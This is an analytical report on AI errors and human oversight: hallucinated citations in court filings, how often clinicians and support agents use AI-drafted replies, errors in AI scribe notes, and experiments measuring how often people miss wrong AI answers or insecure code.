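| Period in 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 |
| Second quarter | 435 |
| Third quarter | 376 |
| Fourth quarter, to 23 November | 117 |

Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He also thinks hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts, because there are relatively few cases.

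Some of the decline will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more rulings. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December, so he seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then, an increase of about a third. The third quarter of 2026 would need 23% more cases to match the first quarter's current total.

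Liu and colleagues wrote in June that the number of filings with hallucinations was growing steadily and that the problem was not correcting itself. Their chart shows a cumulative total, which can't fall, so it doesn't contradict the recent decline. The rapid growth of 2025 has probably stopped, but the size of any fall is uncertain.

Invented cases are the most common error on record. I counted the types of error in the 50 most recent rulings in Charlotin's database as of late January 2026.

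| Type of error | Rulings, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Invented case or other material | 47 |
| Real source misrepresented | 17 |
| False quotation | 10 |
| Outdated law | 2 |

Many rulings involve more than one type of error. Invented cases may be the most common type partly because they are the easiest to prove. Someone can find an invented case by looking up the citation, but has to read a real case to show that a brief misrepresents it. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law. If AI tools are inventing fewer cases but still misdescribing real ones, the number of rulings could fall faster than the number of errors.

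Hicks reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Liu and colleagues point out that people without a lawyer have trouble catching these errors because they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent court cases.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 rulings from June 2023 to October 2025 to see which American lawyers get caught filing AI-drafted text with errors. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 rulings identified the AI tool, which was some version of ChatGPT in 18 and a Westlaw product in six.

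Small firms make up 90% of the firms that were caught, but that doesn't show what share of small firms get caught, or that small firms are more careless. Pfefferkorn notes that small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careful. A large firm may also have colleagues who catch an error before filing, or its own AI system that makes fewer errors.

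### Two cases from draft to discovery

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The airline asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim, and the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply. They said they did so because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. The reply cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, with invented quotations.

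When Avianca's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, a search in an ordinary legal database would have been enough to catch the error. Instead, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by the cases and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Like some of the consultants who asked GPT-4 to check its own work, they had turned to the tool that made the mistake for confirmation.

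In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found they had acted in bad faith and punished them for defending the fake cases as well as for filing them.

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prominent law firms, had much stronger safeguards. According to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026), the firm required lawyers to complete two training modules on AI and tracked who had done so. Its manual told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". It also had a separate process for reviewing citations. The error still reached the court:

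1. Someone used AI in preparing an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings, without following the firm's AI policy.
2. The review of citations failed to find the AI's errors, along with others that seem to have been at least partly human.
3. The firm filed the motion on 9 April 2026.
4. The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, raised the errors, as Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports.
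5. The partner Andrew Dietderich learned of them on 16 April and wrote to the judge two days later to apologise.

Dietderich's letter corrected about 40 errors across several documents, including wrong page references, wrong volume numbers and quotations that weren't in the cited cases. Some of the 40 were formatting slips rather than hallucinations. The firm also reviewed everything else it had filed in the matter and found no other errors that it believed came from AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

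The firm's policy and its review were meant to be two separate checks, but the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Boies Schiller is a large firm with the staff and databases to look up every citation, whereas a self-represented opponent might well have found nothing.

Lawyers can fail to correct an error even after someone points it out. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who used AI to revise a brief and did not verify its citations. When the other side reported invented quotations, he filed a corrected version the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 but did not penalise the firm.

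### Why 2,334 cases don't give an error rate

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares 955 documented American cases with AI errors to the roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000. Clio, which sells legal software, acknowledges that the count includes only errors that somebody caught. The rate also makes AI-drafted filings look safer than they are, because many of the 40 million cases probably involved no AI.

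A filing has to go through several steps before it appears in Charlotin's database:

rulings in the database = filings × share drafted with AI × share of those drafts with an error × share of those errors that the filer misses × share that someone else discovers × share that leads to a ruling Charlotin finds

For simplicity, this treats each filing as having at most one error. We have only fragments of information about each step.

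The best evidence on how many filings are AI-drafted concerns people without lawyers. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in American federal courts, mostly comparing their style before and after ChatGPT's release. The study scored each complaint for signs of AI drafting, set a threshold using older complaints, and subtracted the share that would have crossed it without AI. This left 13.9% of the complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely instead of filling in a standard form. The sample covered civil rights and certain other cases based on statutes, so the share could be quite different in other kinds of cases. The method may also miss AI drafts that plaintiffs rewrote in their own words.

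Self-represented plaintiffs brought an average of 4,152 federal civil cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release and 6,423 afterwards. That increase would have produced more errors even if the tools and the people using them had stayed as reliable as before.

The evidence on lawyers comes mostly from surveys. Hicks cites one in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work in 2026. But an associate who uses AI only to summarise emails counts the same as one who has it write a whole brief.

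| Step | Available evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | About 200 million American filings since 2023 (Clio) | How many contain legal arguments or citations |
| AI drafting | A net 13.9% of certain self-represented complaints (Cohen-Sasson) | Filings by lawyers |
| Error in the draft | 1.23% to about 25% of citations, depending on the ChatGPT model (Liu and colleagues) | Current tools, and subtler errors |
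| Failed check | Individual cases, such as Sullivan & Cromwell's | Errors that lawyers corrected before filing |
| Discovery | Errors that an opponent or judge noticed | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Ruling | 2,334 cases worldwide (Robert) | Errors that courts ignored, or rulings that Charlotin hasn't found |

The failed check matters most in judging whether lawyers rely too much on AI. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time for not checking citations carefully. That may be true, but a lawyer facing punishment has a reason to offer a sympathetic explanation. Lawyers who checked properly and removed an invented case don't appear in the rulings.

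Courts can also miss these errors. *It's “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes a Georgia divorce case in which the trial judge signed an order drafted by the husband's lawyer. The order relied on citations that appear to have been fake, and an appeals court later vacated it. If the wife hadn't appealed, the citations might have gone unnoticed.

The estimate depends heavily on the unknown steps. Suppose lawyers file a million AI-drafted briefs a year and Charlotin records 300 rulings about errors in them. If half of the flawed briefs lead to a recorded ruling, there are 600 flawed briefs, or 0.06% of the total. If only one in 200 does, there are 60,000, or 6%. Charlotin may be right that the problem is small, but his case count is consistent with either rate.

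Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal by Oliver Roberts to make American courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would record rulings missing from the database, but not errors that nobody noticed.

A more direct method would be to check every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained. AI could do some of the work. Liu and colleagues built a checker using GPT-5 and tested it on excerpts from briefs and AI-written case summaries. It found 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct, so people would still have to look up the citations it flagged. They would also need a sample of filings from before ChatGPT's release for comparison, because the checker found several citation errors in briefs from that period too.

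## How often do doctors and customer-service agents use drafted replies?

Support centres and hospitals use software that logs every draft it offers, so researchers can calculate the share that people use. In the largest customer-service study, agents followed 38% of the suggestions they received. Hospital staff have used between 11% and 58% of the available drafted replies to patients, and often rewrote them heavily. These rates all date from 2024 or earlier, and the logs don't record which drafts were wrong.

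### Suggestions during a support chat

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answer technical questions for a company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines, and a typical chat lasted 40 minutes. The company introduced an AI assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. It was built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and 1,636 of the agents used it during the study.

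As the customer types, the assistant shows the agent suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. The customer sees none of this. The agent can send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. If the assistant has too little training data on a topic, it suggests nothing, and 30% to 40% of chats typically had no suggestions.

Average adherence was 38%, and the middle half of agents' monthly figures ranged from 23% to 50%. Adherence counts retyped suggestions as well as copied ones, so it also includes replies that agents would have written in much the same way without the assistant. This may be most common among the best agents, because the assistant's training gave extra weight to top performers' chats.

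At first, agents with more than a year in the job followed 30% of suggestions, compared with 37% for those with less than three months, but the gap closed within five months. The third of agents with the lowest initial rates started below 20% and raised their rates by more than half over the same period.

The assistant increased the problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was about 10% for the fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, and close to 25% for the fifth who followed the most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that following more suggestions made agents faster, because those with the most to gain may have followed the most suggestions. But during software outages, agents who had followed many suggestions early on still finished chats faster than before they had the assistant, while those who had followed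 few did not. This gives some support to a real effect, perhaps because agents learned from the suggestions they used, though outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

Agents worked faster with no measurable drop in quality on average. But the most skilled agents resolved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Their adherence to the assistant's suggestions rose as quickly as everyone else's, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some agents may have been relying on the assistant too much.

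A newer experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba points to a different explanation. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some agents an assistant that drafts a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution at the start of a chat. These agents worked faster and got better ratings than agents without it, but their customers were about as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Among the top fifth of agents, those with the assistant got worse ratings and had more customers come back than those without it, even though top agents used the assistant less and followed it less closely than their colleagues did.

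Copying bad suggestions is therefore unlikely to have caused the top performers' decline. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly later in the chat. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted routines that already worked well. A manager who saw only these agents' low adherence might have concluded that they were using the tool carefully and that nothing was wrong.

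### Drafted replies to patients

Many hospitals use Epic's medical record software, which can draft replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. One model sorts the message into a category, such as test results or medications. A second model writes a draft using the message and parts of the patient's record. The clinician sees both the message and the draft, and can start from the draft or from a blank reply.

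*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 pilot at Stanford that counted a draft as used when the clinician clicked "start with draft". The 162 clinicians' individual acceptance rates averaged 20%, but that average gives someone who answered three messages as much weight as someone who answered 300. Clinicians had drafts available for an average of 59.4 replies each and used 8.6 of them, so the acceptance rate across all those replies was about 14%.

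Other hospitals have reported rates above and below Stanford's. *Poetic or Prosaic?* reported the lowest rate, among primary care doctors at an academic health system. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reported the highest, at a Dutch university hospital in Groningen. Two other 2025 papers reported rates in between. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues) studied a New York health system, and *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* also covered support staff.

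| Study | Period | Users | Drafts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | July–August 2023 | 162 | 20% of those available for a reply (average per clinician) |
| *An AI-Powered Strategy* | August 2023–July 2024 | 323 | 38% (average) |
| *Poetic or Prosaic?* | September 2023–August 2024 | 30 | 11% of those shown |
| Mandal and colleagues | October 2023–August 2024 | 75 | 19.4% of those shown |
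| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | March–June 2024 | 100 | 58% of replies sent |

No hospital appears to have published a usage rate for drafted replies in 2025 or 2026, although the models have changed several times. *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (Snider, 2026) reports that Emory Healthcare in Georgia moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in 2024 and was using GPT-5.1 by April 2026. GPT-4o sometimes produced a draft containing only a placeholder for the clinician to fill in, which Emory has not seen since. GPT-5.1's drafts were wordy and tended to add unrequested advice about emergencies, so Emory wrote new instructions to stop this. The WashU School of Medicine in St Louis, which has extended drafted replies to all its outpatient providers, says about 70% of clinicians are satisfied with them, but that figure doesn't show how often they use them.

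### What clinicians do with a draft

A doctor who clicks "start with draft" can still delete the whole draft. In Groningen, doctors started 529 of 919 replies (58%) from the draft. By the study's main cut-off, which required the final message to match at least 10% of the draft, they made real use of it in only 227 replies (25%). However, a second measure, based on shared words, gave a median overlap of 58% for the other 302 replies started from a draft, compared with 16% for replies started from blank, so some of those doctors probably kept more of the draft than the cut-off suggests.

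One Groningen patient planned to send in a stool sample after a stomach infection. The draft said to wait three weeks because norovirus can remain in the stool that long. The doctor's reply said to wait four weeks, explained what would happen if the result was high, and wished the patient well. We can't tell from a word count whether the doctor was correcting a mistake or applying her own clinic's practice. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), a small study of nine eye doctors answering questions about cataract surgery, found that much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations. Heavy editing is therefore weak evidence that the drafts were wrong.

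Drafts have saved little time, if any. Stanford found no significant change. In *An AI-Powered Strategy*, support staff saved 23 seconds per message and clinicians only three. Doctors may have gained so little because they took longer to start writing when they used a draft. In Groningen's logs, those who kept a substantial part of the draft spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 for those who started from a blank reply, but they took 53 seconds to begin instead of 34. The total was about two and a half minutes either way.

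At the New York system, replies took a median of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for the easier messages. Still, Stanford's clinicians reported a much lower mental workload and less exhaustion after five weeks with the tool. Fewer than half of them completed both surveys, and there was no control group, but starting from a draft could well make replying feel easier even if it saves no time.

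### Why do so many drafts go unused?

Many drafts answer messages that need no written reply. The New York system drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of messages received no response. The 19.4% usage rate must exclude these messages, because otherwise nearly every reply would have started from a draft. If so, about 20 of every 100 messages got a reply, and four of those replies began with the AI's text. *Poetic or Prosaic?* reports similar figures directly. The software generated 66,200 drafts and showed doctors 21,073, of which they used 2,264, or 11% of the drafts shown and 3.4% of those generated.

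These unneeded drafts can easily take more time than the useful ones save. At 24 seconds each, four used drafts save 96 seconds per 100 messages. If clinicians glance at each of the other 96 drafts for one second, they lose all the time they saved.

Some messages should also be answered by phone rather than in writing. Emory's policy is to call patients who mention symptoms that need investigation, and to write only if nobody picks up. In these cases, nurses may leave even a good draft unused because they are following the policy.

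Poor drafts are also part of the explanation. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* assessed AI replies to primary care messages and found that 40% of the 139 general replies had shortcomings in how they conveyed information. In 37%, the shortcomings were in how they gathered it, for example by failing to ask a sensible follow-up question. The model had access to the patient's medications but not the notes from earlier visits. In a 2023 trial in San Diego, some doctors said the drafts were too nice or recommended appointments too readily (Tai-Seale and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*). Better instructions to the model helped in New York, where usage rose from 12% to 20%.

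*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that raters often judged AI replies to be at least as good as clinicians' own. Most of those studies used simulated messages or real ones with identifying details removed. Raters can judge whether a reply is clear and kind, but they might miss an error that the patient's own doctor could catch, such as recommending a drug the patient stopped taking last year.

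Draft quality can also differ between systems. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared drafts for 51 messages and thought the drafts from two systems the hospital ran itself were better than Epic's and would need less editing. The gap was widest for completeness and empathy, and narrower for correctness. Switching systems might therefore raise usage mainly by making drafts more pleasant to send.

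The third possibility is that clinicians are good at choosing which drafts to use. Groningen's neurologists started 95% of their replies from the draft and its oncologists 21%, although the model had the same instructions for every specialty. Oncologists may have received worse drafts, or they may have been more careful with drafts of the same quality, and the usage rates are consistent with both explanations.

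To test whether clinicians select drafts carefully, a hospital would first have to record which messages needed a written reply and which drafts the clinicians saw. Independent doctors could then rate a random sample of those drafts without knowing which ones had been used. If clinicians had used a much larger share of the sound drafts than of the flawed ones, that would be good evidence of careful selection. The hospital would still need to compare the flawed drafts they used with the messages patients received, because a clinician may start from a bad draft and fix it. So far, researchers have mostly studied whether clinicians fix flawed drafts in simulations, including one that gave doctors drafts with known errors.

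### AI-written visit notes

Doctors keep much more of the text when AI writes up a visit. AI scribes record the conversation with the patient and draft the note for the medical record. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who created 7,545 notes this way in the summer of 2024. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 of the notes. Doctors left 14.9% of these notes untouched. In the median note, doctors changed 9% of the words, though averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

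The doctors also rated 356 drafts from their own visits.

| Problem in the draft | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18% |
| Contained something the AI made up | 11.5% |
| Wrongly included or misattributed something from the visit | 9.3% |
| Could lead to unfair treatment of some patients | 1.1% |

About one draft in 20 had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan, and another wrongly said that a patient had diabetes.

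We can't get a miss rate from these numbers because the doctors who rated the drafts also had to catch the errors, so the count leaves out anything they overlooked. The 14.9% of notes that went unedited could all have been among the 68% that the doctors considered faultless, or some could have contained errors that nobody saw. An independent reviewer could check for missed errors by comparing the recording with both the draft and the signed note. *For the record*, a review of these tools, warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the doctor has to notice what isn't there. It also cites a study of notes made with speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those are shares of notes, about one in eight flawed notes was still flawed after review.

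Retention figures for notes depend heavily on how the analyst treats additions. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors deleted only 2,274 of the 44,589 words that the AI wrote, so they kept 95% of its text, but they also added 18,140 words. The vendor at Davis counts additions as edits and divides by the length of the final note, which would put retention here at about 62%. Doctors had to add a median of 50 words to each draft, so the 95% figure alone makes the drafts look more finished than they were.

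More recently, WashU reported that clinicians keep 85% of the text from an AI scribe made by Abridge, which supplied the figure. WashU links it to an estimated 85% cut in the time spent drafting notes, but doctors still have to read the text they keep.

Retention can be high even if doctors don't like using the tool for every visit. In the emergency department, only nine of the 40 senior doctors with access used it. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports a survey of clinicians at the hospital group Mass General Brigham. Of those who responded, 31% estimated that they used AI drafts in at least three-quarters of visits, and 35% estimated that they used them in less than a quarter. Doctors who find the drafts poor can stop using the tool, and the editing data then leaves out their rejections.

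### Comparing drafts with code completions

Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that their 38% rate is similar to published rates for GitHub Copilot, where individual developers used 27% to 46% of suggestions. The units differ enough that the similarity may be a coincidence.

| Material | What counts as use | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Pressing a key to accept | Suggestions shown | About 30% |
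| Customer-service suggestion | Copying it or typing nearly the same words | Suggestions made | 38% |
| Reply to a patient | Clicking "start with draft" | Mostly drafts shown or available for a reply | 11% to 58% |
| Visit note | Leaving the AI's words unchanged | Words, as calculated by the vendor | About 91% (median note) |

A support agent who retypes a suggestion counts as having used it, but a programmer who does the same does not, so agents would have the higher rate even if both groups behaved identically. A doctor who opens a draft and deletes all of it also counts as having used it, much like a programmer who accepts a completion and then removes it.

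Rejecting a suggestion also creates more work in some tasks than in others. A programmer can ignore a completion and keep typing, and a clinician can leave most messages unanswered or respond by phone. But every visit needs a note, so a doctor who rejects the scribe's draft has to write one herself. That alone could explain why doctors keep about nine-tenths of the words in their drafted notes but use a minority of their drafted replies, even if they read both with the same care.

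## How many errors do people miss when researchers know where the errors are?

Researchers can measure a miss rate directly if they know which of the AI's outputs are wrong. In the experiments that come closest to this, doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors in drafted replies to patients, and volunteers in a laboratory followed about four-fifths of the wrong answers a chatbot gave them. These experiments were small or artificial. Also, even a high miss rate leaves few errors in finished work if the AI is rarely wrong.

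Researchers put errors into some of the AI's output, or identify errors the model made itself. They then count the errors that remain after people use or review all the output. Few studies also include both things needed to interpret that count: correct output, which shows whether people can tell good from bad or just reject a lot, and a group without AI, which shows how many of the same mistakes people would have made anyway.

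### Drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 practising primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to fictional patients and could edit them before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

- a typo in the name of a medication
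- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about a stomach bug for a child who had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the flawed drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

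Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each flawed draft without any edits. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% of the doctors must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that took any edit as a sign of careful checking would have counted these doctors as careful.

With only 20 doctors, the estimates are rough. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true rate among similar doctors could be from about 43% to 82%. The study also had no group writing replies from scratch, so we can't tell how many of the misses were due to over-reliance on the drafts. Some doctors who overlooked the ketoacidosis in the draft might also have overlooked it if they had seen only the patient's message.

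### Wrong advice on diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors, and left all six unaltered for the rest.

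Doctors in the group with errors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Only three of their six cases contained an error. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the group with errors was about 29 percentage points less accurate on the flawed cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others never saw the wrong advice, the drop among those who consulted ChatGPT was about 41 points.

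The difference in accuracy between the two groups is not a miss rate, and it doesn't quite measure over-reliance either, because the comparison group had good advice. The control group in the consulting experiment had no AI. A doctor who couldn't have solved a case alone would have been right with good advice from ChatGPT and wrong with bad advice, without giving up a correct answer of her own. The trial shows that wrong advice lowers accuracy even among doctors trained to question it, but not how much of the difference came from misplaced trust.

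In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology, 43 of whom had finished their residency, 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical literature, and could change their own. The researchers recorded both answers, so they could see when a doctor switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing CORA's. CORA made the errors itself, so they are more like the errors doctors would meet in practice than errors invented by researchers.

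CORA's help raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. It led them to correct 110 answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, doctors who had been right saw wrong advice. They kept their answer in 31 of these decisions (64.6%) and abandoned it in 17.

The published counts also imply that the doctor's first answer and CORA's advice were both wrong in 44 decisions, all of which ended in a wrong answer. In total, 61 of the 92 decisions with wrong advice (66%) ended in a wrong answer. That is close to the miss rate for the patient replies, but in 44 of the 61, the doctor was already wrong before seeing CORA's advice. Some of these doctors may also have kept a wrong answer that differed from CORA's.

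Doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the citations supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. A source that looks relevant may stop people from checking further. But the doctors judged the citations themselves, so some may have rated a source as supportive because CORA's answer had already convinced them. In an earlier experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, clinicians became less accurate when they received systematically biased AI advice, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

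### Wrong answers to reasoning questions

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) has the largest set of planted errors. Its participants came from a university laboratory and an online panel and were not recruited as professionals. They answered seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a question of this kind, a pen and a notebook might cost $2.20 together, with the notebook costing $2 more than the pen. Many people would say the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10.

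In the main experiment, 238 of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to a random selection of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It included a short explanation with each answer. The other 121 participants had no AI.

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Accuracy was 45.8% without AI. For those with access, it was 71.0% on questions where the chatbot was right and 31.5% where it was wrong. Both of these figures include questions on which they never consulted it.

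The 79.8% is a true miss rate, but over-reliance accounts for less than half of it. People without AI got 54% of the questions wrong. For every 100 wrong answers the chatbot gave, the people who consulted it followed about 80. If they would have done about as well alone as the people without AI, they would have gotten about 54 of those 100 questions wrong anyway, so the chatbot caused only about 26 of the errors. This estimate is rough, because people who trusted AI more and enjoyed thinking less were more likely to consult it.

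The chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. Those with access rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without.

The results for doctors and for these volunteers count different things, which matters more than the differences between the percentages.

| Study | Participants | Wrong AI output | What happened | Comparison |
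|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 practising doctors | 4 of 18 drafts | Missed 66.6% of the errors | None |
| Pakistani trial | 44 qualified doctors | 3 of 6 recommendations, for half of the doctors | 76.1% of first-choice diagnoses right, over all six cases | 90.5% with unaltered advice |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians in dermatology | 92 of 736 decisions | 66% of wrong advice ended in a wrong answer | The same doctors' first answers |
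| Shaw and Nave, main experiment | 359 volunteers, not recruited as professionals | About half of the chatbot's answers | Followed 79.8% of the wrong answers they saw | 121 people without AI |

### Catching errors or rejecting more

A low miss rate doesn't prove that someone is good at finding errors. A doctor who rewrote every draft from scratch would miss almost no errors, even if she couldn't tell a good draft from a bad one. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure separately how well a person can distinguish correct suggestions from incorrect ones and how readily she rejects suggestions in general.

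The theory assumes that every draft makes the reader suspicious to some degree and that she rejects any draft above a certain threshold. Wrong drafts arouse more suspicion on average, but the two kinds overlap. Her sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

*d′* = z(share of wrong items rejected) − z(share of right items rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% has a z of 0, and a share of 10% has a z of about −1.28. A doctor who rejects 50% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones therefore has a *d′* of 0 − (−1.28), or about 1.28. Someone who rejects drafts at random has a *d′* of zero, however many she rejects.

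If the same doctor became more suspicious but no better at spotting errors, she might reject 80% of wrong drafts. Her miss rate would fall from 50% to 20%, but she would also reject about 33% of right drafts, and her *d′* would still be 1.28. The change would be an improvement only if preventing the extra errors mattered more than the time she spent replacing right drafts.

Shaw and Nave report how often people rejected right answers and how often they rejected wrong ones, so we can calculate *d′* for each of their experiments. One experiment added a 30-second limit per question. In another, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after each question whether they had been right.

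| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 |
| Time-limit experiment, no limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 |
| Time-limit experiment, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 |
| Payment experiment, no payment or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 |
| Payment experiment, payment and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 |

With 30 seconds per question, people rejected more wrong answers than in the main experiment, so their miss rate was lower. But they rejected right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. This may be partly because some people ran out of time. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the time limit itself changed how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Payment and feedback made people reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Even so, they followed 58% of the wrong answers,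 and office workers seldom learn within seconds whether a suggestion was right.

These values treat each group as one person, which tends to understate *d′* if people differ in how suspicious they are. For the dermatology questions, the same calculation gives at least 0.84. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 34% of decisions where CORA was wrong, and departed from its answer in 10% of those where it was right. Calculating *d′* for the drafted replies to patients would require knowing how many of the 14 sound drafts the doctors rejected. It isn't obvious what would count as a rejection, since a doctor can edit a sound draft because she prefers her own wording.

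### Security flaws in code

The two best-known experiments on programmers and security date from 2022, and their results conflict. Researchers asked people to write programs with or without AI, then looked for security flaws in the finished code rather than planting errors in advance. This method doesn't give a miss rate, but it allows a comparison with unaided work, which was missing for the drafted replies.

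For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) recruited 54 people and randomly gave about two-thirds of them an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. After some quit or failed a screening question, 47 remained, 33 with the assistant and 14 without. Of these, 85% were students and the rest were professionals. Both groups could search the internet.

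| Task | Secure solutions with AI | Secure solutions without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify it | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

One participant asked the AI for code to sign a message, fixed a missing import, wrote tests and submitted the code once it passed them. The participant had checked properly that the code worked but had not checked whether it was secure, and it was not.

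On every task, people with AI also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group did. Among those with AI, people who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure code.

The evidence that AI made the code worse is weaker than it looks in the table, because the control group was so small that 43% of it is only six people. Once Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' experience and for testing several tasks, the difference was not statistically significant on any single task. Across all tasks, a gap this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time.

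The study's records also show that an acceptance rate is a poor measure of security. Participants without security experience copied 22% of the AI's outputs on the encryption task and 25% on the database task, while those with experience copied 9% and 7%. All four rates are below the usual 30% for code completions.

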